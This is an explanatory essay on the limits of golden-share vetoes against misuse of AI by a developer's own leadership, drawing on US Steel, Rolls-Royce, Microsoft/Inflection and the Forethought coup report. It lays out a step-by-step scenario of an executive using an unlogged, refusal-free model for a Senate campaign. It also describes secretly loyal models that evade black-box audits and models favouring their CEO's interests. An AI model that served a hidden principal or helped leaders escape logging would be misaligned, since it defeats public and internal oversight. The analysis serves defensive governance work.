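# Limits of an ownership veto against misuse by an AI developer's own leadership

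## What an ownership veto is, and what leaders could do without selling anything

An ownership veto is a right to block certain acts of a company. It can be attached to a share or written into the company's charter or a separate agreement, and it covers only the acts it lists. The best-known kind is the golden share, which usually belongs to a government and has little or no value as an investment. Its holder can typically block a sale of the company, a change of control or a transfer of important assets.

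In 2026, American politicians began to discuss public stakes in the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models. A veto over the sale of a company is an obvious thing to ask for in such a deal, but it may protect the public less than it seems to. The people who run an AI developer already have the models and don't need a buyer if they want to use them to gain power for themselves, so a right to stop a sale may never apply.

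### Where golden shares come from

The term "golden share" dates from Britain in the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher's government was selling off state-owned companies. Hult's *With his 'golden share' in U.S. Steel, Trump turns to a mechanism* (2025) describes it as a compromise in which private investors got the company and the government kept a say in how it was run. Other European governments took similar rights when they privatised their own companies.

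Golden shares were mainly meant to guard against unwanted buyers. A state that sells a company to investors has some choice over the first owners but none over later ones, which matters if the company runs airports or builds warships. The later legal history fits this reading. In the early 2000s the European Court of Justice struck down several golden shares because they hindered would-be investors and so unjustifiably restricted the free movement of capital. Britain had to give up its golden share in the British Airports Authority in 2003. It kept those in Rolls-Royce, BAE Systems and two Babcock dockyards, all in defence, and took a new one in Royal Mail in 2025 as a condition of letting a Czech group buy the company.

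An ownership veto can legally cover more than sales. Hult also describes the golden share that Yandex, the Russian search company, granted to a "Public Interest Foundation" in 2019, which lets the foundation temporarily replace Yandex's management. The US government's golden share in US Steel covers the transfer of production and jobs abroad. But outsiders notice most of the acts on these lists, because a sale involves a buyer and a contract, and a factory that moves abroad leaves a workforce behind. The holder therefore hears about the act in time to object, and the veto depends heavily on that.

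### Five terms

A restaurant in rented premises can supply an everyday example for each of the terms that matter most here.

A **trigger** is an act named in a veto's text that cannot go ahead without the holder's consent. If the lease requires the landlord's consent before the restaurant passes the lease to someone else, passing on the lease is a trigger. Repainting the dining room and serving spoiled food are not triggers, because the lease doesn't require consent for them.

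**Leadership** means the executives, founders and senior technical staff who decide how a developer's models are trained, used and released. In the restaurant, that includes the owner-chef and the kitchen manager, but not an investor who put up half the money and has no say in the menu.

**Internal deployment** is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public ever gets access. The model can run on the same hardware as the company's products and may be more capable than any of them. Because the company isn't selling anything when it uses the model this way, there is no customer and no sales record.

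**Monitoring** means that someone outside the leadership has continuing access to records of what the company does with its models. For example, a food inspector has continuing access if they can read a refrigerator's temperature log on any day of the year, but not if they can only visit once, by appointment.

An **affirmative mandate** is a duty to do something, such as report, test or share access, as opposed to a ban or a requirement to get consent. For example, a rule might require a kitchen to write down the refrigerator's temperature each morning and report any suspected food poisoning.

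The landlord in this example can keep out a new tenant, but that power gives the landlord no knowledge of what the kitchen serves and no say over it.

### Three routes to power without a transaction

*Private use of models.* Leaders can use the company's models for their own purposes, such as planning a political campaign, breaking into a rival's computers or making trades based on the models' analysis. They could also train a model to have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. The research group Forethought examined the extreme case, AI-enabled coups, in a 2025 report.

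*Secret deployment.* Leaders can deploy a model in the company's own systems or someone else's without telling the board, the government or the public that it is running or what it is doing.

*Capability hoarding.* Leaders can keep a growing lead in AI capability inside the company by not releasing or sharing its strongest models. Outsiders then have to deal with the company without knowing what it can do.

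In all three cases, the shares stay with the same holders, no asset leaves the company and control does not change. One group of leaders could also combine these cases by holding back the best model and using it privately.

Like an ownership veto, a pre-release government review depends on an outward event. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before public release (Fortune, 2026). Such a review can catch a dangerous product, but it does not cover a model that the developer never intends to release.

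### Why the question is live in 2026

By 1 December 2026, the US government had taken stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Government shareholding on this scale would have seemed strange a few years ago. AI developers are a natural next step, and several people with the power to bring it about have said so. It is less clear what a stake would be for. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, distinguished sharing out AI's economic gains from strengthening public oversight, two purposes that are easy to confuse. A share that pays a dividend does nothing for oversight unless some power comes with it, so the terms of each proposal matter.

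Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It is the only one of the three proposals with a full legal text, and it covers votes and board seats as well as money.

The central device is a tax that companies pay in stock. Under the U.S. Senate bill, a company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI would have to issue new shares until the Treasury held 50 percent of its equity. A company with 100 shares outstanding would therefore issue another 100. It would do this for each class of shares, so the Treasury would get half the votes even where founders hold shares with extra votes. If a company has 100 ordinary shares with one vote each and 10 founders' shares with ten votes each, the founders start with half of the 200 votes. After the tax there would be 400 votes, of which the Treasury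 would hold 200 and the founders 100, or a quarter.

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the fund's votes. The president would nominate its seven members from lists that congressional leaders draw up, the Senate would confirm them, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would also place directors on each company's board, and they could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit without breaching their legal duties to the company.

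The bill gives the government as many directors on each board as the fund's shares entitle it to elect. In a company where shareholders do not choose every director, that could be fewer than half, rather than the "equal representation" Sanders promised in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*.

The legislation has no separate veto clause, but the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, said that the commission would use its voting shares to block harmful decisions. Where a motion needs more than half of the votes, a holder of exactly half can defeat it but cannot pass it alone. That amounts to a veto over anything that comes to a shareholder vote, such as a merger or a change to the charter. Shareholders do not vote on what the chief executive asks an unreleased model to do. Directors can ask about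 a wider range of matters, but only if they know about them.

The bill would do little to inform them, because it doesn't require developers to report how they use their models internally. Its new reporting rule would require large purchasers of AI services, computing equipment and robotics to tell the tax authorities what they bought and from whom. That is sensible for collecting a tax, but a model used inside the company that built it has no purchaser, so nobody would file a return. The $200 million threshold has a similar weakness in principle, because a developer that kept its models to itself and sold very little would fall outside the bill altogether.

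The bill has not become law. When Sanders released it, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and a senator would then have to introduce it again.

In early July 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* values it at more than $40 billion, based on the company's $852 billion valuation. Under the plan, the other leading American developers would also contribute 5 percent each. The shares would go into a common fund modeled on Alaska's, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a dividend.

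Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that OpenAI sees the proposed stake as a way to give the public a share of the financial gains from AI. The reported terms include no board seat or veto, and they don't specify whether the shares would carry votes. Voting rights would make little difference to control, since a holder of 5 percent cannot block a majority decision alone.

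The talks were at a "conceptual" stage when the offer became public, The Decoder noted, and the plan might need an act of Congress. Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would join, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. No agreement has become public since.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump told reporters that he was talking with the heads of the largest AI companies about the government acquiring "pieces" of their firms. He spoke of a partnership with the American public and said he was considering dividend payments, as NOTUS reported in *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives About Acquiring ‘Pieces’*. In the reported remarks, he did not mention votes, board seats or a veto. A person familiar with the matter had told NOTUS that Anthropic was not in talks about giving the government equity.

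By December, discussion of a government stake had moved on to Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use. Trump had not proposed a stake to the company, and EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026) gave no size, price or timetable for one.

A government with few formal rights can still have considerable influence over a company. Intel, another chipmaker, gave the government 9.9 percent of its shares in 2025. Primack (2026) reported in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* that papers from a shareholder lawsuit indicate Intel's board did not think it had much choice. According to the board's materials, a Commerce Department lawyer had told the chief financial officer that this was not a negotiation and that a refusal would have consequences. A government that can pressure a company this way may get what it wants without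 a veto. But it still has to know what to ask for, and such pressure does not reveal what a company's leaders are doing in private.

A stake also changes the incentives of whoever holds it. Axios pointed out that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a vested interest in deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. *AI*, a paper from the American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes both the Sanders and the Trump approach, argues more broadly that public stakes blur the line between regulator and market participant. The paper focuses on competition and innovation, but the argument also applies to safety, because a shareholder that profits from a developer's growing advantage has a reason not to look too closely at how the company's leaders use it.

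### The order of work

Anyone designing or judging an ownership veto for an AI developer should start with its text, because the holder can block only what it lists as a trigger. They should then ask at what point, if any, leaders would need the holder's consent for private use, secret deployment and capability hoarding. If there is no such point, the natural thing to try is a stronger ownership right, such as a longer list of triggers or control of the board. Lawyers know how to write these rights and companies know how to operate under them, so their limits are worth exploring before building anything new. Monitoring and affirmative mandates then have to cover what these rights miss. They need to be drafted as exactly as the veto, specifying which records the monitor can see, what the leadership must report, to whom, and how soon.

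## How to read a veto and find what it covers

Four questions show whether an ownership veto would stop a particular act, whether that act is the sale of an AI developer or the secret use of one of its models:

1. Is the act on the trigger list?
2. Does the holder learn of it before it takes effect?
3. Will the holder use the veto?
4. Will the company obey, and what happens if it does not?

The veto fails if the answer to any of them is no. The chance that it stops an act is therefore a product:

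P(stopped) = P(triggered) × P(noticed in time) × P(used) × P(obeyed)

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. For example, P(used) is the chance that the holder objects to an act, given that the act is on the list and the holder knows about it. P(obeyed) is the chance that the company complies once the holder has objected.

Suppose the leaders of an AI developer want to sell it, and the charter lists a sale as a trigger. The first factor is 1. A sale involves a buyer, lawyers and usually a regulator, so the holder will almost certainly hear of it in time, with a probability of perhaps 0.98. The holder might like the buyer or not want to upset investors, so the chance of a veto might be 0.8. Few buyers would pay for a company whose transfer a court could undo, so the leaders are likely to obey a veto, with a probability of perhaps 0.95. The chance that the veto stops the sale is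 therefore 1 × 0.98 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 0.74. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real veto.

Now suppose the founder has engineers train a model to serve the founder personally, and the charter doesn't mention training. The first factor is 0, so the product is 0 whatever the other factors are. Adding such training to the list would raise the first factor to 1 but wouldn't help the holder find out about it. If the holder has a 1 in 20 chance of finding out in time, and the last two factors stay as they were, the product is 1 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.04.

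The formula leaves out deterrence. Leaders who expect a refusal may drop a plan before anyone has to veto it, so an unused veto can still do some good. But leaders have no reason to expect a refusal if the act is unlisted, and little reason if they think they can hide it, so deterrence is weak where the veto is weak. A government can also stop an unlisted act by other means, such as the kind of pressure it put on Intel, but that is not an effect of the veto.

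### The US Steel charter

The US government's golden share in US Steel is the obvious model for an American veto over an AI developer. It came out of a takeover. Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, agreed in 2023 to buy US Steel, and President Biden blocked the purchase on national security grounds. President Trump allowed it in June 2025 on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement, which included the share. Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, and Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025) both list acts that need the government's consent. Together the lists cover:

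- changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or moving its legal home out of the United States
- transferring production or jobs abroad
- closing, idling or selling plants
- reducing or delaying $10.8 billion of promised investment
- cutting employees' base salaries
- buying competing businesses in the United States
- certain decisions on trade, labour and foreign sourcing.

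The share also lets the government appoint and remove one independent director. It pays no dividend and carries no other votes.

This list is long for a golden share and covers much more than sales, but it still has gaps. When the United Steelworkers union opposed the takeover, one of its main fears was that the new owner would move work to non-union plants. The share does not prevent that, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026). The company needs consent to move a job from Pittsburgh to Osaka but not to move it to a non-union plant in another American state, although the worker in Pittsburgh loses the job either way.

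Some of the triggers also expire. S&P Global (2025) reported that the ban on closing, idling or selling the plant at Granite City, Illinois, lasts until 18 June 2027, and the ban for the company's other plants until 18 June 2035. Both bans have exceptions for temporary idling and for acts of God. The protection of base salaries runs through 2030, according to Newsio. A reader should therefore ask the first question about a specific date, because an act that triggers the veto one year may not trigger it the next.

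The public can read the charter to see which actions need consent, but has to rely on summaries for the rest of the arrangement. The companies had not published the complete national security agreement when Butler (2025) described its terms in *US Steel buyout gives Trump a new power*.

### Granite City

In early September 2025, less than three months after the takeover, US Steel told the 800 workers at its Granite City plant that operations would stop in November. According to a Wall Street Journal account retold in *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick learned of the plan and called US Steel's chief executive, David Burritt. Lutnick told him that he would not allow operations to stop and that Trump would use the golden share. US Steel reversed its decision on 19 September and promised to keep supplying the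 plant with steel slabs "indefinitely", according to AIST's *Trump Uses ‘Golden Share’ to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025).

All four answers were favourable here. Closing or idling the plant was on the list, and the veto over it had almost two years left to run. The company might have disputed that the veto applied, since it planned to keep paying the workers and the charter makes an exception for temporary idling, but it gave way before the point had to be settled.

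The government had about two months' notice, which doesn't seem to have come from a request for consent. In Paoli's account, the company told the workers first, and Lutnick found out afterwards. The government's own director doesn't seem to have been the source either, since Trump (2025), in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, appointed a Commerce Department lawyer to that seat on 20 November, two months after the reversal. The veto worked because a company cannot shut a steelworks without telling the people who work there. Far fewer people would have a reason to know about a model that a few engineers run on the company's own servers.

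On the third question, the holder had a strong incentive to act, because a closure so soon after Trump approved the takeover would have confirmed the union's warnings. The incentive will not always be so strong. The charter gives the veto to Trump personally, or to someone he designates, while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments at other times. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, told Bloomberg Law, in the article that Portside republished, that the share would give workers significant leverage under a consistently pro-union president but was otherwise "a wild card". A holder can also misuse a veto, which is a separate problem from failing to use it.

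Experts disagree on the fourth question. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, treats the government's rights as legally enforceable and notes that US Steel had so far complied. In *Did Trump effectively nationalize US Steel with his 'golden share'?*, Bauerle Danzman (2025) asked what the government could do if Nippon Steel invested less than it had promised, and judged the enforcement options relatively weak, especially if the company were short of money.

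Granite City doesn't settle the disagreement, because it tested the easier case, a plant closure. Managers have to act to close a plant, so the government can preserve it by refusing consent. Cutting an investment is also on the list, but managers can do that by leaving the money unspent, and refusing consent doesn't get anything built. For an AI developer, P(obeyed) should likewise be lower where the public needs the company to do something than where it needs the company to refrain.

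### A British special share

British golden shares, which the companies' own documents call special shares, are usually narrower. Rolls-Royce, which makes nuclear propulsion units for submarines, is an example. Under its articles of association, it needs the government's written consent to wind itself up voluntarily, to change certain protected articles (including the one that creates the special share), or to dispose of a material part of either the nuclear business or the whole group.

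Part of the business is "material" if its net assets, its sale price or its average profits over three years come to at least 25 percent of the relevant total. Suppose, with invented figures, that the nuclear business has net assets of £400 million and average profits of £40 million. Rolls-Royce could sell a workshop with net assets of £80 million and average profits of £8 million for £90 million without consent, because the three ratios are 20, 20 and 22.5 percent. If it sold a second workshop of the same size as part of a connected transaction, the two would count together under the articles, and the company would need consent for both.

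That adding-up rule is well drafted because it stops the board from selling the business piece by piece. The articles also treat some dilutions as disposals. If a subsidiary issues so many new shares to an outsider that Rolls-Royce loses control of it, that can need consent even though Rolls-Royce has sold nothing. But transfers between companies in the group do not need consent. An AI developer with the same clause could move its best model to a subsidiary that very few people knew about, and the veto holder would have no right to object.

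The British government gets little information with its share. It can attend and speak at general meetings but not vote. It also receives notice of proposed changes to the definitions in the articles and has 20 business days to object that a change would harm its rights. If it doesn't answer in time, the company can go ahead, so a holder can lose the veto by missing the deadline even after being notified.

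Article 18 does not cover how Rolls-Royce runs the nuclear business from day to day. This matters less than a similar gap would for internal deployment at an AI developer, because the British government is the customer for the submarine reactors and sees what it is buying.

A longer list can cover more than these articles do, including ordinary business conduct. The US Steel agreement, for example, bars the company from letting its average spot price fall below 85 percent of a market index, according to S&P Global. Such rules raise problems of their own.

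### Can the dialogue start if nobody announces anything?

The best argument for golden shares is that they are more flexible than fixed rules. The Harvard Law Review comment argues that a golden share creates something like a principal-agent relationship, in which the company owes the government, as a stockholder, a degree of loyalty. The government can therefore make the company put the national interest first when it conflicts with the company's own. The comment adds that a golden share lets the government decide case by case. A traditional national security agreement sets limits that the company may not cross, even if the market changes. Under a golden share, a company that wants to take a listed action can make its case to the government, which can agree. The comment calls this an "ongoing dialogue".

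This is persuasive for transactions. An AI developer might want to sell a large stake to a foreign investment fund. A flat ban would stop both harmless and dangerous deals. Under a veto, the developer could offer to keep its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in the United States and give the fund no access to them, and the government could consent on those terms. The charter's drafters don't have to foresee the terms. Granite City is another example, though that conversation began with a threat and lasted only days.

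The company and the government can discuss a plan only if the company asks for consent or the government hears of the plan some other way. If leaders are privately using a model to plan a political campaign, and the charter doesn't list that use, they don't have to ask. If the charter does list it, only honest leaders will ask. The flexible approach therefore works best with the companies that worry the public least. Economists who study principals and agents usually start from the fact that the agent knows things the principal doesn't, and a right to refuse consent doesn't change that.

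The US Steel arrangement includes more than a veto. It also has the government's director and a Government Security Committee, which Friedman and colleagues describe as three independent directors who supervise compliance with the agreement and report to the board and the government. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, the statute behind the agreement, requires such agreements to enable effective monitoring of compliance. A defender of golden shares could fairly point to these safeguards, which show that the drafters did not expect the veto to work by itself. But the committee supervises only compliance with the agreement, so it has nothing to report if an act breaks none of the agreement's terms.

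The same statute limits how far anyone can copy the US Steel model. Section 721 lets the government review foreign acquisitions of American businesses, and Trump obtained the golden share as a condition of approving one. If an American developer's leaders never seek a foreign buyer, the government has no such deal to review, and a veto over the company would need another legal basis, such as a new law or a voluntary agreement. The Harvard Law Review comment, though enthusiastic, concludes that golden shares may only rarely be the right solution, even for the foreign takeovers that Section 721 covers.

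### Deals that are not sales

An ownership veto should be strongest over sales, but in the AI industry one company can take over most of another's useful parts without buying it. In a licence-and-hire deal, a larger company recruits most of a smaller company's staff and pays to license its technology. The smaller company continues to exist, with the same shareholders.

Microsoft did this with Inflection, a start-up that had built a chatbot called Pi. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired several Inflection employees, including the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later understood that Microsoft had hired almost all of Inflection's team. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual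 property, paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring, and extended more credit to the company.

Suppose a government had held a golden share in Inflection that let it veto a sale of the company, a change of control or a transfer of important assets. Inflection's shareholders kept their shares, so the company was not sold and control did not change. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection still owned its technology and could license it to others. The employees were not company property and were free to resign. A lawyer might argue that the licence transferred an asset in substance, but it would be far from certain that this triggered the veto. The shareholders also had to agree to the waiver, and a government shareholder might have refused. Refusing would have preserved a right to sue Microsoft, but it would not have given the government a right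 to keep the team at Inflection.

Some special shares would make the argument harder still. Articles that the Post Office Inquiry collected as evidence exclude revenue deals in the ordinary course of business from the definition of a "major transaction". The exclusion is sensible for a postal company, because otherwise the government would have to approve large contracts to carry mail. But an AI developer earns its revenue by letting others use its models, so with the same wording its leaders could present a very large licence as an ordinary sale.

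The CMA found that it could review the Inflection deal even though Microsoft had not bought the company. Under British merger law, the test is whether two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct, and an enterprise is a set of business activities and need not be a separate company. The CMA reasoned that AI technology goes out of date quickly without further development, so the team that develops it is the core of the business. It concluded that hiring a team with the relevant know-how might count as a merger even if the buyer took nothing else. Microsoft had also taken a licence, which let the team continue Inflection's plans inside Microsoft. The CMA cleared the deal on 4 September 2024 because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

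The dates bear on the second question. The CMA sent Microsoft a request for information three days after the deal was announced. But it opened its formal inquiry only on 16 July, almost four months after the announcement, according to the CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024). The deal had already taken effect, so the CMA treated it as completed. A competition authority can sometimes order a company to undo a completed merger, but it is much harder to make seventy engineers return to their former employer or to take back what they have told the new one.

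Other cases show that a regulator's power to review a deal depends on the legal test. The European Commission also thought the Inflection hires could amount to a merger, but Bird & Bird, a law firm, noted that an EU court ruling in another case, Illumina/Grail, disrupted its investigation in September 2024. The court had held that the Commission could not review mergers referred by national authorities that lacked the power to review them themselves. The CMA found that it had no jurisdiction over Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral. According to Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships*, this was because Microsoft would hold less than 1 percent of Mistral's shares and the other agreements did not make Mistral dependent on it.

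Someone drafting a veto for an AI developer can use the CMA's reasoning and define the trigger by what an arrangement results in. The veto could require consent for any arrangement, in one step or several, that gives another company the ability to carry on a material part of the developer's model-building. It could expressly name staff transfers and licences, add connected deals together as the Rolls-Royce articles do, and require notice a fixed number of days before anyone signs. Leaders could still dispute what is "material", and no clause can stop individual engineers from resigning. But a deal like Inflection's would probably need the veto holder's consent, and the holder would have a chance to hear of it before it was signed.

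Even this wording applies only where another company acquires something, as Microsoft did from Inflection.

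## Leaders who use models privately or deploy them in secret

When the chief executive of an AI developer uses the company's model for private ends, no other company acquires anything, so even a veto that covers licences and staff transfers doesn't apply. The executive needs access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, computing power to run it and some privacy. An executive can get all of these by instructing employees.

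### How access to a model turns into power

Suppose the Senate will soon vote on a bill to regulate AI developers, and a chief executive would like a friendly candidate to win a close Senate race first. The executive could proceed like this:

1. The company finishes training a new model. The model runs on the company's own servers, and customers will not get it for several months.
2. The executive asks for a version without the usual refusals, which will help with requests that the public version would turn down.
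3. The executive tells the security team to keep these sessions out of the ordinary logs because they concern confidential legal matters.
4. The executive reserves enough computing power to run several thousand copies at once.
5. The copies study the voters, draft messages for different groups, look for weaknesses in the opponent's record and suggest which donors to approach. The executive passes the best of this to the campaign as personal advice.

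A new senator now owes the executive a favour, although no shares or assets have changed hands. Some of this might break campaign finance law, which would give an election regulator, but not the veto holder, a reason to act. An executive might also take any of the first four steps for an ordinary business reason, so an uneasy employee would have little evidence of misuse.

Model versions that don't refuse requests already exist. In the Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe "helpful-only" models, which have few safety guardrails and were available to developers' employees when the report came out. Davidson et al. expect developers to restrict access as models become more dangerous. Developers can have good reasons for this, as Anthropic did when it restricted the release of Claude Mythos. But the restrictions may not bind a chief executive,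 who could demand unmonitored access on the grounds that it saves time or reduces legal liability. Employees would find that hard to prevent. A security measure that keeps a dangerous model away from most of the staff can therefore leave the leadership as its main users.

Senior technical staff have opportunities too. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote the report, said he thought the people best placed to alter a model's loyalties were those who do the last stages of its training, because they shape its personality and goals. Another team tests for hidden goals and might catch the change, unless the two teams worked together or the training team could see the tests. Davidson therefore wants developers to keep the two teams' work separate. He and the interviewer, Daniel Filan, both said they didn't know how the companies organise this internally,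 and a veto holder with no access to the company wouldn't know either.

Making money is probably the simplest private use. A leader could trade on a model's analysis of markets and spend the profits on lobbying or buying a newspaper. A leader could also use a model for political strategy, which needs no money. Davidson and colleagues suggest a capable model could advise on which alliances to form, which positions to take and which legal loopholes to exploit.

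Models were already strong at persuasion in 2025. Davidson recalled an experiment on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. An AI researched each person and tailored its argument to them. As he remembered it, the AI's comments ranked close to the top percentile for persuasiveness. Filan thought the study would probably never be published because it had broken the forum's rules.

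A leader could also use a model to break into the computers of a rival or a regulator. This would be hard to police from inside the company, because finding a flaw in software is also the first step in fixing it. Until somebody exploits the flaw, an attack can look like routine security work.

Secret deployment goes further than private use because the model keeps working when nobody is asking it questions. For example, an executive could run an unannounced model on the company's internal messages and have it flag employees who seem likely to complain to a regulator. The board might know that the company has the model but not that the executive is using it this way.

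### The Forethought report

Davidson and colleagues consider the most extreme outcome, in which one person or a small group uses AI to seize control of a country. They note that even dictators depend on other people, since soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall and workers can strike. If AI systems could do all of these people's jobs, a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

The argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. In April 2025 the authors described such AI as far beyond existing models. Models have advanced a great deal since then. They now run on classified military networks and do a growing share of the work of building new models.

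The report names singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access as risk factors. They work differently for a company's leader than for a head of state.

An AI system has a singular loyalty if it obeys one leader and has no stronger commitment to the law or to an institution. A head of state can ask for this openly. For example, a president who is commander-in-chief could argue that military robots should simply follow orders, as drones always have. A chief executive can plausibly claim the same authority over the company's own systems. If the executive replaces human researchers with AI systems that obey only the executive, there may be nobody left who would refuse an improper order or call a journalist.

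Models may favour their leaders even if nobody trains them to. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports 5,757 trials in which eight frontier models from different laboratories advised a fictional company on investments that cost money at the start and pay off later. The models favoured the personal incentives of the chief executive they reported to, even at the company's expense. The experiment tested only investment advice, so it doesn't show that a model would break the law for its boss or help with a coup. It does suggest that leaders may get some personal loyalty without asking for it, in which case there would be no order for an investigator to find.

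Secret loyalty matters more for company leaders than for heads of state. A president can say in public that the government's AI should be loyal to the president, and may be able to make that happen. A chief executive who wants influence over systems outside the company has to hide that influence. Davidson and colleagues consider leaders inside AI developers the most likely source of secret loyalties. In their scenario, a chief executive directs an AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and that generation passes the loyalty on to its successors. Years later, the armed forces buy a system that one of these models designed. They may test it carefully, but the key step, making the models secretly loyal, happened long before they placed the order.

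Exclusive access means a few people can use much stronger AI than anyone else. A developer's leaders have this by default whenever a new model is running only inside the company. A head of state would have to intervene heavily in the company's work to get the same access.

A plotter could do this without controlling a whole army. In the interview, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect that it will. Soldiers don't want to be on the losing side, so a small force can win by appearing likely to win. The Forethought report cites Ghana, where ten soldiers carried out a coup in 1981. Davidson reckoned that a plotter might need the secret loyalty of only 10 percent of military AI systems if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

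### How likely is it?

The report argues that the possibility of leaders trying to seize power is serious enough to guard against, although it doesn't estimate how many would want to and notes that the most plausible culprit starts out wanting something more modest.

In the interview, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, a figure he called "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a handful of companies would build the most powerful AI, that their chief executives would face few effective checks, and that these executives would use their position to gain somewhat more influence. He was less sure that an executive would do something as extreme as planting a secret loyalty, or that it would work. He suggested 40 percent for each of these steps, which gives a combined chance of 16 percent, a little more than his overall estimate. He also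 wondered whether the total should be higher, since either a president or a company could stage the coup.

The number itself is worth little, but it matters that Davidson's doubts are about the final, drastic steps. He finds it likely that a leader would use AI to become somewhat more powerful, and that step is already enough to harm the public.

Filan pointed out that arms manufacturers build fighter planes but don't use them to overthrow governments. Davidson replied that the planes need crews, who are trained by the military and believe in the rule of law, and that a plot would need several suppliers to collude. Autonomous weapons could remove the crews, and a market with only one or two leading AI developers could remove the need to collude. The comparison would fail completely only if both changes happened. The report recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent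 developers because a plot would then still require collusion.

Filan also argued that plotters should fear their own AI system, because one that can hide its loyalties from everyone else might be hiding something from the chief executive too. People who run leading AI companies have comfortable lives, and even a 1 in 20 chance of handing the world to a hostile AI might deter most of them. Davidson answered that it is much easier to train a model to carry out a particular deception than for a model to work one out unaided, so the company could have good evidence that its model wasn't deceiving it. He conceded that a plotter would have to push the model into the armed forces faster than rivals pushed theirs, and that a leader who worried about hostile AI would hesitate to do that. This fear would mostly restrain leaders who are already cautious.

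Davidson himself raised the best objection to the company route. A plotter who relies on a secret loyalty has to keep it secret for a long time and risks getting caught, unlike a president who demands loyalty in public. The company stores old models and records of their training data, and five years later somebody may invent a test that exposes the loyalty. Military systems are also likely to combine hundreds of different AI systems, some of which suspicious contractors will review. Davidson expected that for much of the period in which AI improves fastest, plotters would conclude from their own analysis that they might get caught.

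But this objection has little force against private use. An executive who asks a helpful-only model for campaign advice hasn't changed the model, so better tests in five years will find nothing wrong with it. Only the logs could show what happened, if the company kept them.

Davidson and colleagues also consider whether safeguards could survive a leader who wants to remove them. They accept that a powerful leader could remove many of them, but a company cannot abolish government oversight by itself, and other powerful people would resist losing their own access to information. They also expect many leaders to be opportunists, who would seize power if an easy chance arose but would not work hard to create one. If that is right, a modest obstacle could stop most attempts, but it would have to stand in the leader's way, which an ownership veto usually does not.

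### Secret loyalties

A secretly loyal model serves a person or group called its principal, which could be a foreign state or an executive at the company that built the model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, counts a loyalty as secret if nobody has disclosed it to the people who operate, audit or use the model.

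Such a loyalty can be narrow or broad. A model with a narrow loyalty might give everyone sound financial advice except about one particular company. A model with a broad loyalty would look for chances to help its principal in everything it did.

If a developer announces that its model favours the developer's own products, customers can go elsewhere and legislators can object. The position paper accepts that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with such open loyalties. They can't deal with a loyalty that nobody knows about, so the paper calls for technical defences.

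Its case for taking the threat seriously rests partly on experiments in which researchers trained simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, which anyone can download. The loyalties went undetected in black-box audits, in which the auditor can only question a model and study its answers. The experiments show that a hidden loyalty is technically possible, but not that anyone has planted one in a commercial product or that the broader kind would work.

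The paper calls the threat addressable because a secret loyalty has a beneficiary. An auditor can list the likely principals, starting with the chief executive, and compare how the model treats them with how it treats other people. A model that has gone wrong by accident could have almost any goal, so an auditor may not know where to begin. How much the comparison reveals about secret loyalties depends on how much access the auditor has to the model's internals and training records.

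The paper also cites a case that is harder to interpret, in which a model already in public use consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

### Grok in 2025

The model was Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok answers questions on Musk's social network X, where users noticed three times in 2025 that something had biased its answers.

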